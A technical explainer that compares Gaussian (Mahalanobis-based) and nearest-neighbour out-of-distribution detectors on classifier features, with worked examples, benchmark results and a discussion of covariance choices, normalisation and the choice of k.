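# Parametric and non-parametric out-of-distribution detectors: when a Gaussian model of the features helps and when to do without one

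## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and the two ways to describe normal data

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a trained machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. Classifiers need one because an ordinary classifier always outputs one of the categories in its training data, even when none fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Without a detector, the classifier labels the selfie as a dish. The same weakness is dangerous in a self-driving car, where the detector should trigger a warning and hand control to the driver.

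In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the distribution that the model learned from and should handle. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another distribution. The boundary between them depends on the task. For most classifiers it follows the labels, so a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, while a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID because the model should cope with blur. Yang and colleagues note that some high-risk uses, such as medical image classification, need a stricter boundary, where any departure from the training conditions justifies withholding a prediction.

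### From an input to a decision

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the layer before the output produces a list of numbers called the feature vector. In ResNet-18, a small and common image network, this vector has 512 entries. Training tends to place the feature vectors of same-class inputs close together, which is why detectors usually work on these vectors rather than on raw pixels.

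The detector also needs a reference set of ID examples, usually the training data, whose feature vectors show what normal data looks like. For each new input, the network computes a feature vector $z$, and the detector turns $z$ into a score $s(z)$, where a higher score means more abnormal. The detector flags the input if $s(z)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ and accepts it otherwise.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set the threshold from ID data alone, at the value that accepts a high fraction of them, typically 95%. The ID examples held out for this purpose form the calibration set. No OOD examples enter the procedure, which is convenient, since nobody can collect a fair sample of everything a deployed model might meet. (Many papers, this one included, flip the sign so that a high score means normal. The decisions are the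 same.)

### Near and far inputs, and two measures of success

Near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the ID data, are much harder to detect than far OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, includes both kinds for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects but from other classes. The far OOD datasets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

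ImageNet's thousand categories are too varied for similarity of meaning to clearly separate near OOD datasets from far ones, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how well detectors performed on them. "Far" on that benchmark therefore means "easy" by definition, and a performance gap between the two groups is not an independent finding.

Two numbers summarise how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs. One is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the threshold is set so that 950 of the ID images pass. If 290 of the OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 29%. Lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", which fits this definition only if ID is the positive class. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From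 a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) states this convention explicitly. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as positive. Read literally, their version measures the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is a different quantity, so it is important to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their figures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen ID input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more normal than ID inputs. Swapping which class counts as positive leaves AUROC unchanged if the direction of the score is also reversed.

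An average over several OOD datasets can hide large differences between them. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 37.94% for a Gaussian detector and 29.15% for a nearest-neighbour one. But the Gaussian detector did much better on house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%) and much worse on scenery (83.50% against 47.84%). The kind of OOD inputs a deployed model will receive can matter more than the average.

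### Two ways to map where normal data lie

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work, so they propose one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if it puts nearly all of its probability in regions where the in-distribution (ID) data have almost none. Under that definition, a detector needs to estimate where ID data are dense so that it can flag inputs that fall where they are sparse. Statistics offers two strategies for making this estimate.

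A parametric detector assumes that the ID features follow a certain family of distributions and estimates its parameters from the reference set. The usual family is the Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, whose parameters are a mean and a covariance (a table of how widely the features spread and how they vary together). After fitting, the detector needs only these parameters and can discard the examples. It scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean measured in units of the data's spread in each direction.

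A non-parametric detector assumes no fixed family of distributions. It keeps the reference examples and scores each input against them. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, for instance, is the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th closest reference example. This distance implicitly estimates density, because a small distance means that k examples lie in a small ball around the input. Histograms and kernel density estimation are also non-parametric. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on every reference example and adds the bumps up. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) applies it to OOD detection. Non-parametric methods still have settings to choose, such as k or the width of the bumps.

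The two families are the ends of a range. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) orders distance-based detectors from compact parametric summaries to highly local methods that use individual examples. Mixtures of Gaussians fall in between, describing the data as several clusters, each with its own mean. Gaussian detectors for classifiers are usually mixtures with one cluster per class. Adding clusters makes the description more local. When there is one cluster per reference example, all with the same width, the mixture is a kernel density estimate with Gaussian kernels.

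A detector can also combine parametric and non-parametric methods. *COMBOOD* (2026) puts a nearest-neighbour distance and a Mahalanobis distance on a logarithmic scale and merges them into one score. In its experiments, the combination worked best when the two distances used different features from the same network, so some of the benefit may come from the extra information rather than from combining two kinds of density estimate.

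### An example with two clusters

Suppose the ID data are one-dimensional, with half following a Gaussian centered at 0 and half following a Gaussian centered at 10, each with standard deviation 1. Almost no ID data lie around 5.

A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has a mean of 5. Its variance is the variance within each cluster plus the squared distance of each cluster from the overall mean, $1 + 5^2 = 26$, so its standard deviation is about 5.1. Under this model, 5 is the most normal value, with a density 1.6 times that at 0. In the true distribution, the density at 0 is about 134,000 times that at 5.

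Choosing the threshold carefully doesn't help. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID data accepts everything between about −1.6 and 11.6, including the empty middle. For OOD inputs between 3 and 7, FPR95 is 100% and AUROC is practically 0, far worse than guessing. The same detector would still catch an input at 20, so a test that used only far OOD inputs could fail to reveal the fault.

Using the distance to the nearest neighbour avoids this problem. With 1,000 reference examples, the one closest to 5 is typically a little under 2 away, while the one closest to 0 is a few thousandths away. The score at 5 is hundreds of times higher, so the detector flags it.

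The single Gaussian fails because it is misspecified, meaning that its assumed form does not match the real form of the ID data. More data would not fix this, because even with a million examples the estimates would only settle more precisely on a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1. A parametric detector with the right form, two Gaussians centred on 0 and 10, flags the point at 5 because it lies five standard deviations from either centre.

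The benefit of assuming the right form is clearest when data are scarce. Suppose there are only ten reference examples, five per cluster. The lower five fall at −1.2, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.2, roughly the average positions for five sorted draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the upper five follow the same pattern around 10. Someone who knows that the data form two Gaussian clusters of equal spread, and which example belongs to which cluster, has to estimate only the two centres and the shared standard deviation. The centres come out at 0 and 10 and the standard deviation at 0.92, close to the true value of 1. In a real sample, the average of five such examples would typically miss the true centre by about 0.45. These three estimates give a smooth score everywhere, including where there are no examples.

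The distance to the nearest example still flags 5, since the nearest example is 3.8 away. Its finer ranking depends mostly on where the examples happened to fall. The value 1.2 scores 0 because there is an example exactly there, while 0.85 scores 0.35, even though values near 0.85 are actually more common. A larger k would reduce this effect, but with only five examples per cluster, k can't be raised much. At k = 6, the sixth-nearest example to 0 is in the other cluster, so 0 scores 8.8 while 5 scores only 5.0, and the empty middle once again looks more normal than the centre of a cluster.

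Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can see the clusters by eye. How close the features are to Gaussian seems to depend on the network. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) examined a residual component of the features in several image networks and found it near-Gaussian in some and heavy-tailed in others, with extreme values more common than a Gaussian predicts. A kNN score came within about 0.01 AUROC of the best parametric model on the near-Gaussian networks and beat all the parametric models on the heavy-tailed ones. No parametric family was best on every network. These results favour kNN as a default when reference data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about the ten-example case, where a correct assumption can help most.

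### Two meanings of "outlier"

The word "outlier" often causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. It can mean an OOD input that a detector built from clean data receives at test time. It can also mean a bad example in the reference set, such as a corrupted image or a mislabeled photograph. Having bad examples in the reference or calibration set is called contamination.

*Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes two tasks. Novelty detection starts from training data without outliers and tests whether a new observation belongs with them. Outlier detection starts from data that already contain outliers and looks for the region where most of the data concentrate. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction and note that outlier detection has no separate test stage, because all the observations are available from the start.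 It can be used to clean a dataset before training. OOD detection, as the term is used here, is novelty detection, though its reference set may well need cleaning first.

Whether the reference set is clean affects which outliers a method can find. Five hundred selfies sent to a food classifier may form a tight cluster, and a detector built on clean food images can flag them all because the reference set has no examples in that region. If the selfies are in the reference set, they create a dense region that most methods will treat as normal. The scikit-learn guide states that its outlier-detection methods assume outliers lie in low-density regions and so cannot form a dense cluster.

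Even one bad example can harm a detector when the reference set is small. Adding a single mislabelled point at 5 to the lower cluster of the ten examples above reduces the nearest-neighbour distance at 5 to zero. It also distorts the fitted Gaussians. The lower centre moves to 0.83 and the shared standard deviation nearly doubles, to 1.75, so 5 is now only 2.4 standard deviations from the nearest centre, down from 5.4.

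### Adding a score to a finished model

Mahalanobis and kNN scores are both post-hoc, meaning that an engineer can add them to a finished network without retraining it. The network's predictions stay the same on inputs that the detector accepts. Yang and colleagues consider avoiding retraining important for adoption, since retraining a production model can be prohibitively expensive.

The detector is limited by what the features capture, because it measures density in feature space, where a network can place two very different inputs close together. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) scored surveillance video with off-the-shelf features, once by nearest-neighbour distance and once with a single Gaussian. The two detectors reached AUROCs of 0.707 and 0.704 when the normal reference frames and the test footage came from the same dataset, but fell to chance level (0.505 and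 0.497) when the footage came from a different dataset. According to the study, the features mainly encoded the look of a particular scene, and the choice of score could not make up for that.

Better features can improve detection more than a better score. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, replacing the Gaussian score with kNN on the same ordinary network cut average FPR95 from 37.94% to 29.15%. Keeping kNN and retraining the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together in feature space, cut it further to 11.07%. The second gain isn't available to anyone who can't retrain the network.

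## How Gaussian feature detectors score an input

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the Gaussian detector that later versions build on. The detector fits one Gaussian to each class in feature space and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

### Fitting the classes and computing the score

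Building the detector takes one pass over the reference set. The network turns each of the $N$ labelled examples into a feature vector $z_i$ with class label $y_i$. For each class $c$, which has $N_c$ examples, the detector stores the mean feature vector:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

It then computes a single covariance matrix for all classes, to which each example contributes its deviation from its own class mean:

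$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the shared covariance matrix is an average of the class covariances, weighted by each class's share of the examples. The distances between class means don't affect it, so it measures only the spread within classes.

A new input with feature vector $z$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, and its score is the smallest of them:

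$$d_c(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c), \qquad s(z)=\min_c d_c(z)$$

The class with the nearest mean need not be the class that the network predicts.

The inverse $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ exists only if the reference features vary in every direction. Often they don't, and the usual substitute, according to *Igeood* (2022), is a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to directions without spread. A deviation from the ID data in such a direction therefore adds nothing to an input's score, even though no reference example deviates that way.

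Lee and colleagues also added two refinements. The first changes the input slightly to lower its distance, which separated ID from OOD inputs further in their tests. The second computes distances at several layers of the network and combines them in a weighted sum. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, the two refinements together raised AUROC from 93.92% to 99.14%. But the refinements need tuning, and the best results came from tuning on images from the same OOD dataset as the test. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned on ID images and adversarial images (images altered to fool the network), AUROC for a CIFAR-100 network against house numbers fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. Müller and Hein report that researchers have since moved to using only the features just before the output, so published "Mahalanobis" figures from different years may come from quite different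 detectors.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a single class with mean $(0,0)$, variance 4 horizontally, variance 0.25 vertically and no correlation between the two. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and the squared distance reduces to

$$d(z)=\frac{z_1^2}{4}+\frac{z_2^2}{0.25}$$

The point $(3,0)$ has squared Mahalanobis distance $9/4=2.25$, and the point $(0,2)$ has squared Mahalanobis distance $4/0.25=16$. The second point is four standard deviations from the mean and the first is one and a half, even though the first is farther away in ordinary distance, 3 units compared with 2.

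If the class is Gaussian, its squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. In two dimensions, 95% of ID inputs have a squared distance below 5.99, so a detector with that threshold accepts $(3,0)$ and flags $(0,2)$. About 32% of ID inputs have a larger squared distance than $(3,0)$, and about 1 in 3,000 have a larger one than $(0,2)$.

The accepted region is an ellipse that reaches 4.9 units from the mean horizontally and 1.2 vertically. A detector based on ordinary distance would need a circle of radius 3.95 to accept 95% of the same data, and that circle includes $(0,2)$.

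### The two assumptions and the case for them

The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Ordinary classifier training doesn't enforce either assumption. Lee and colleagues justify both by linking them to softmax, the function that turns a network's final outputs into class probabilities.

Suppose the assumptions hold, and let $\beta_c$ be the share of inputs in class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to $\beta_c\exp(-\tfrac12 d_c(z))$. Expanding $d_c(z)$ produces a term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is the same for every class because the classes share $\Sigma$. It therefore cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. What remains in the exponent is linear in $z$:

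$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top z+b_{c'})},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\beta_c$$

This has the same form as a softmax output layer, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian class distributions.

The hedge is necessary because the derivation works in only one direction. A softmax layer gives the probability of each class at a given $z$ but does not constrain how often that $z$ occurs. We can take any distribution of features and divide the probability at each point among the classes in the softmax proportions. The resulting classes can have almost any shape, and the softmax classifier is still exactly right for them. An OOD detector needs an estimate of how often each $z$ occurs, which the classifier does not provide.

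Consider two equally common classes with one-dimensional Gaussian features, means −1 and 1, and variance 1. The probability of the upper class (the one with mean 1) at $z$ is $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. Now suppose that all features lie between −3 and 3, with the density of the upper class proportional to $e^{z}$ and that of the lower class to $e^{-z}$. The probability of the upper class is still $1/(1+e^{-2z})$, so the same softmax classifier is optimal, but the density of the upper class now rises up to 3 and drops to zero beyond it. A Gaussian fitted to this class has a mean of 2.01 and a variance of 0.91. An input at 3.5, where ID data never occur, scores about 2.4 and is accepted, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 2.6.

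As experimental support, Lee and colleagues showed that classifying test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matches the accuracy of the softmax classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this result as support for the assumptions, but it is weak evidence because choosing the nearest mean depends only on differences between distances. The test therefore covers the boundaries between classes and not the outer edges of the data. In the bounded example, the nearest-mean rule and the softmax classifier both put the boundary at 0, so the rule would pass this test even though its model of the data is badly wrong. Examining the features directly gives better evidence, and Müller and Hein found heavier tails than a Gaussian allows in several strong image networks.

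### What the assumptions buy when they hold

A shared covariance matrix pools information across classes. In a 512-dimensional feature space, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which is too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for each class. A shared matrix uses all 50,000 images.

A new class can also use the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues added classes to a trained network without retraining it, by computing each new class's mean and updating the covariance. They started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the rest one at a time. The resulting Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0% on a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with a retrained output layer and 32.9% for a classifier using Euclidean distance to the class means.

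The fitted Gaussian determines the score even in regions with no reference examples. In the two-dimensional case, $(4,0)$ scores 4 and $(0,4)$ scores 64, whether or not any reference examples lie near either point.

A Gaussian model also gives a threshold without calibration data. In 512 dimensions, the chi-square distribution puts the 95% limit at about 566. Slightly more than 95% of ID inputs pass, because the score is the smallest distance over all classes, which can't exceed the distance to the correct class. A typical ID input scores around 512, and scores below 400 almost never occur. But a feature vector exactly at a class mean scores 0, so the detector treats it as perfectly normal even though practically no ID example lies near it.

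The computation needed to score an input doesn't grow with the reference set. The detector multiplies the input's feature vector by one matrix and compares the result with $C$ stored means, where $C$ is the number of classes. If the features have $D$ dimensions, the means and covariance matrix take up as much memory as $C+D$ feature vectors. For ten classes in 512 dimensions, that is 522 vectors, compared with 50,000 for a detector that keeps the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

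### Relative Mahalanobis distance and near OOD inputs

The squared distance is a sum over directions. A covariance matrix has $D$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the features are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, and $l_j$ is the input's displacement from the mean along it, then

$$d(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

For an in-distribution (ID) input, each feature direction adds about 1 to the score on average, whatever the variance along that direction. A displacement of a given size adds much more to the score along directions where the variance is small.

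Ryo Kamoi and Kei Kobayashi used this decomposition in 2020 to explain why the score detects far OOD inputs so well. They argue that much of the signal comes from low-variance directions that do little to separate the classes. The features of ID images vary little along these directions, so an unfamiliar image whose features deviate even slightly along them gets a large score, like the point $(0,2)$ above. Part of their evidence is a simpler score that ignores class labels and fits one Gaussian to all the features. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, note that this simpler score performs well on far OOD inputs such as house numbers against CIFAR-10. If the signal depended on the classes, discarding the labels should have made detection much worse.

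For near OOD inputs, Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the label-free score reached an AUROC of 52.88%, barely above chance, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score reached 74.98%. On average, the OOD inputs differed from ID inputs only along the 120 directions with the highest variance. The remaining directions still contributed a large part of the score, which obscured the difference. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised AUROC to 79.72%, but finding that number required trying every possible cutoff on the OOD data.

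A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how this happens. They generated two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The class means are −1 and 1 in the first dimension and identical in all the others. OOD inputs lie around −3 and 3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance. But random variation across all the dimensions already gives an ID input a squared distance of about 1,024, give or take 45. An extra 64 is often hard to distinguish from that variation, and AUROC is only 83.13%.

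Their remedy is to subtract a background distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the reference features regardless of class, with mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, and let $d_0(z)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance to it. The relative Mahalanobis score is

$$s_{\text{rel}}(z)=\min_c d_c(z)-d_0(z)$$

Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio of $z$'s density under the background Gaussian to its density under the best-fitting class. Along directions where all classes have the same mean, the background and class Gaussians nearly coincide, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, this removes the effect of the 1,023 uninformative dimensions. An ID input scores around 0, an OOD input at 3 scores about $64-8.5=55.5$, and AUROC rises to 100%. On the real CIFAR-100 task, AUROC rises from 74.98% to 81.08%.

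In principle, the cancellation can remove useful signal. If an input is eight standard deviations from the mean in the second simulated dimension and normal in the first, that deviation adds 64 to both distances and leaves the relative score unchanged. Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the far OOD signal in directions like this one, which don't separate the classes. However, the loss doesn't show up in benchmark averages. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compares the two scores on the OpenOOD benchmark. The relative score was at least as good on far OOD inputs for all three ID datasets, with gains of 0.02 to 13.7 percentage points. Its gains on near OOD inputs were larger, from 1.1 to 21.3 points.

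How much the relative score helps depends on how the network was trained. Ren and colleagues found that it beat the plain score in every test, by 3.2 to 16.5 points, when the features came from large pre-trained networks that had not been fine-tuned on the ID classes. Much of the advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned the same kinds of network on those classes. The plain score was even slightly ahead, at 94.42% to 93.09%, for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. They conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling ID from OOD inputs, which leaves less for the background to cancel.

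Bacterial DNA sequences were an exception. Even after fine-tuning, the AUROC was 55.87% for the plain score and 72.04% for the relative score. On a smaller network that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch for this task, the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10% as training continued, even though the classifier became more accurate. The relative score improved along with the classifier, so it is the safer choice for someone who has no OOD examples to check for such a decline.

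Linderman and colleagues give a second justification for the relative score. They start from a Bayesian clustering model that assigns some probability to a cluster with no examples yet, so an outlier is the first member of a new cluster. If the clusters share a covariance, lie far apart relative to their width and contain many examples, the log-odds that an input belongs to a known cluster closely track the relative Mahalanobis score. This justification still assumes Gaussian clusters, so it is still necessary to check that the features form them.

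### Letting classes differ in shape

A shared covariance is too loose for compact classes and too strict for spread-out ones. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart in one dimension, with variances 1 and 9. Their pooled variance is 5, and the 95% chi-square limit is 3.84. An input 4 units from the compact class's mean scores 16 with that class's own variance but only 3.2 with the pooled variance, so the detector wrongly accepts it. An input 5 units from the spread-out class's mean scores 2.8 with that class's own variance but 5 with the pooled variance, so the detector wrongly rejects it.

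The obvious alternative is to estimate a covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ for each class. The score then needs an extra term, because a spread-out class has a lower density at its centre than a compact one:

$$s(z)=\min_c\left[(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)+\log\lvert\hat\Sigma_c\rvert\right]$$

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes the standard Mahalanobis distance as using a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas Lee and colleagues use a single matrix shared by all classes. Anyone reusing published results should check which version produced them.

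Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes far more data than estimating one shared matrix. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a 768-dimensional feature space, a shared matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and separate matrices have about 295 million in total. Separate diagonal matrices, which record each feature's variance and ignore correlations, have 768,000.

Linderman and colleagues tried a compromise in which each class has its own covariance, but a prior pulls the estimates towards the average across classes. The data determine how strong the pull is. They tested this with full matrices, diagonal matrices, and diagonal matrices with a scale factor for each class. The scale factor is included because a class with above-average variance in one feature tends to have it in most others. The table gives their AUROCs in per cent.

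| Covariance and score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, plain Mahalanobis | 85.41 | 90.15 | 58.86 | 69.29 | 78.97 | 92.57 |
| Shared, relative Mahalanobis | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.97 | 80.03 | 92.59 |
| Per class, full | 90.63 | 93.50 | 79.22 | 81.20 | 70.66 | 86.31 |
| Per class, diagonal | 89.14 | 90.86 | 79.22 | 82.88 | 80.60 | 90.85 |
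| Per class, diagonal with scale factor | 88.30 | 90.70 | 78.05 | 79.29 | 80.98 | 90.72 |

The per-class scores also compare each class with a background, so the relative score is the fair baseline for them. Full per-class covariances gained about a point on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and lost more than nine points on near OOD inputs for ImageNet. Diagonal per-class covariances gained up to a point on those near OOD inputs but lost almost two on far OOD inputs. None of the per-class models consistently beat the shared covariance, even though Linderman and colleagues found that the ImageNet class covariances differ by more than sampling error can explain. Evidently, a shared covariance that is wrong but stable can perform better than more realistic covariances that the data can't estimate reliably.

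Gaussian mixtures relax the assumption of one Gaussian per class. They model the density of the features as

$$p(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

where $\pi_m$ is the share of the data in component $m$, and the score is $-\log p(z)$. The components need not correspond to the labels, so a truck class that splits into fire engines and pickups can have a component for each. The usual fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each component and re-estimating the components from those probabilities. The engineer has to choose the number of components $M$, and every added component with its own covariance needs enough examples to estimate it.

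Müller and Hein report that Gaussian mixtures have worked as OOD detectors on small datasets, but with changes to the network's training, such as limits on how much each layer can stretch its input. Attempts to add Gaussian mixtures to already trained networks at ImageNet scale had not succeeded by 2025.

Ren and colleagues tried a still more flexible model, replacing the Gaussians with normalising flows, neural networks that learn a density. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the flow alone reached an AUROC of 76.10%, slightly above the plain Gaussian score's 74.91%. Subtracting a background model raised the flow's AUROC to 78.34% and the Gaussian's to 81.01%.

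## How nearest-neighbour and related detectors score an input

Sun and colleagues replaced the fitted Gaussians with the reference examples themselves. Their kNN detector, which doesn't use class labels, works as follows:

1. Run every reference example through the network and divide its feature vector by its length (L2 normalisation). This gives unit vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
2. Store these vectors.
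3. For a new input, compute a unit feature vector $z$ in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to the stored vectors.
4. Take the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector, $z_{(k)}$, as the score: $s(z)=r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$.
5. Flag the input if the score exceeds $\lambda$, the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

The search adds only about 3 milliseconds per image, even with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images as the reference set. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for the network and the search together, compared with 7.0 for the network with a plain softmax score.

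Papers that report a "kNN" baseline don't always use this procedure. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance, which gives the same decisions on unit vectors because two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ lie $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$ apart, so both distances produce the same order. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a baseline that averages the distances to all $k$ neighbours and doesn't normalise. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) normalises, but takes its threshold from the reference examples' own $k$-th neighbour distances, which requires excluding each example's zero distance to itself.

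Normalising the features has a large effect on detection. Using the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours instead of the distance to the $k$-th seems to matter little, since Sun and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well when each had its own best $k$.

### Why the features need normalising

On an ImageNet network with contrastive training, removing the normalisation raised kNN's FPR95 from 38.47% to over 99%. This is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random, which would give an FPR95 of 95%.

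Sun and colleagues trace this to feature vectors tending to be longer for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two ID vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 units apart. An OOD vector of length 2 at 80° to an ID vector is 9.9 units from it, so it looks slightly more normal despite the larger angle. After normalisation the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the OOD vector is correctly placed farther away.

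The length of a feature vector carries information because it differs between ID and OOD inputs. With plain Euclidean distance, this difference tends to shift the score in the wrong direction, and normalisation removes it.

### From a distance to a density

Let $p(z)$ be the density of the ID features at $z$, let $m$ be the number of dimensions, and write $r$ for $r_k(z)$. The ball of radius $r$ around $z$ contains $k$ of the $n$ reference examples, so it holds a share of roughly $k/n$ of the ID probability. Its volume is $c\,r^m$, where $c=\pi^{m/2}/\Gamma(m/2+1)$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (in two dimensions, $c=\pi$). If the density is roughly constant across the ball, the probability inside is also about $p(z)\,c\,r^m$. Setting the two equal gives

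$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,c\,r^m}$$

*Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014) credits this estimator to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, use $k-1$ instead of $k$, which makes the estimate exactly right on average when the density inside the ball is uniform. If the features are normalised, the exponent becomes $m-1$ and $c$ takes a different value, because unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it.

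Neither change affects the detector. Since $k$, $n$ and $c$ are the same for every input, a larger $r$ always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on distance is also a threshold on density.

The estimated density itself can be badly wrong. In the earlier example with ID clusters at 0 and 10, suppose there are 1,000 reference examples and $k=10$. The tenth-nearest example to the point 0 is typically about 0.025 away, while the tenth-nearest to 5 is about 2.7 away. At 5, the formula gives a density of 0.0019, over a thousand times the true value of 0.0000015. Zhao and Lai explain that in a sparse region the ball has to grow until it reaches denser ones, and the estimate is an average over the whole ball. Far from the data, their estimate falls so slowly that its total probability is infinite.

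A detector can tolerate this error because it uses only the order of the scores, and an input at 5 still scores about 100 times higher than one at 0. The kNN score also works in the earlier example of two classes cut off at −3 and 3, where the fitted Gaussian accepted an input at 3.5. With 1,000 reference examples and $k=10$, that input scores about 0.52, while nearly all ID inputs score below 0.2.

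### Choosing k

With a small $k$, the score depends on where a few examples happened to fall. The probability inside the ball varies between reference sets by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 100% at $k=1$, 14% at $k=50$ and 3% at $k=1{,}000$. A large $k$ gives a steadier score, but the ball is bigger, so the score smooths over gaps and small clusters.

Because the two effects oppose each other, the best $k$ depends on the size $n$ of the reference set. According to *Optimal Recovery of Local Truth*, the density estimate converges to the true density only if $k$ grows with $n$ while $k/n$ goes to zero. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry suggested $k=\sqrt n$, which would be about 224 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and about 1,130 for ImageNet.

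Sun and colleagues instead tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and picked the one that worked best on artificial outliers, which was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The outliers follow a method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). Some are pure noise. The rest are ID images altered by averaging two together, cutting one into 16 patches and shuffling them, adding speckle noise, shifting colour channels or inverting colours.

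Setting the threshold requires only ID data, but choosing $k$ requires an assumption about what outliers look like. For ImageNet, the $k$ selected using artificial outliers was also the best on the real OOD datasets. Artificial outliers may be a worse guide to near OOD inputs, which are intact images of unfamiliar things, and a user with sensor readings or text would have to create a different set.

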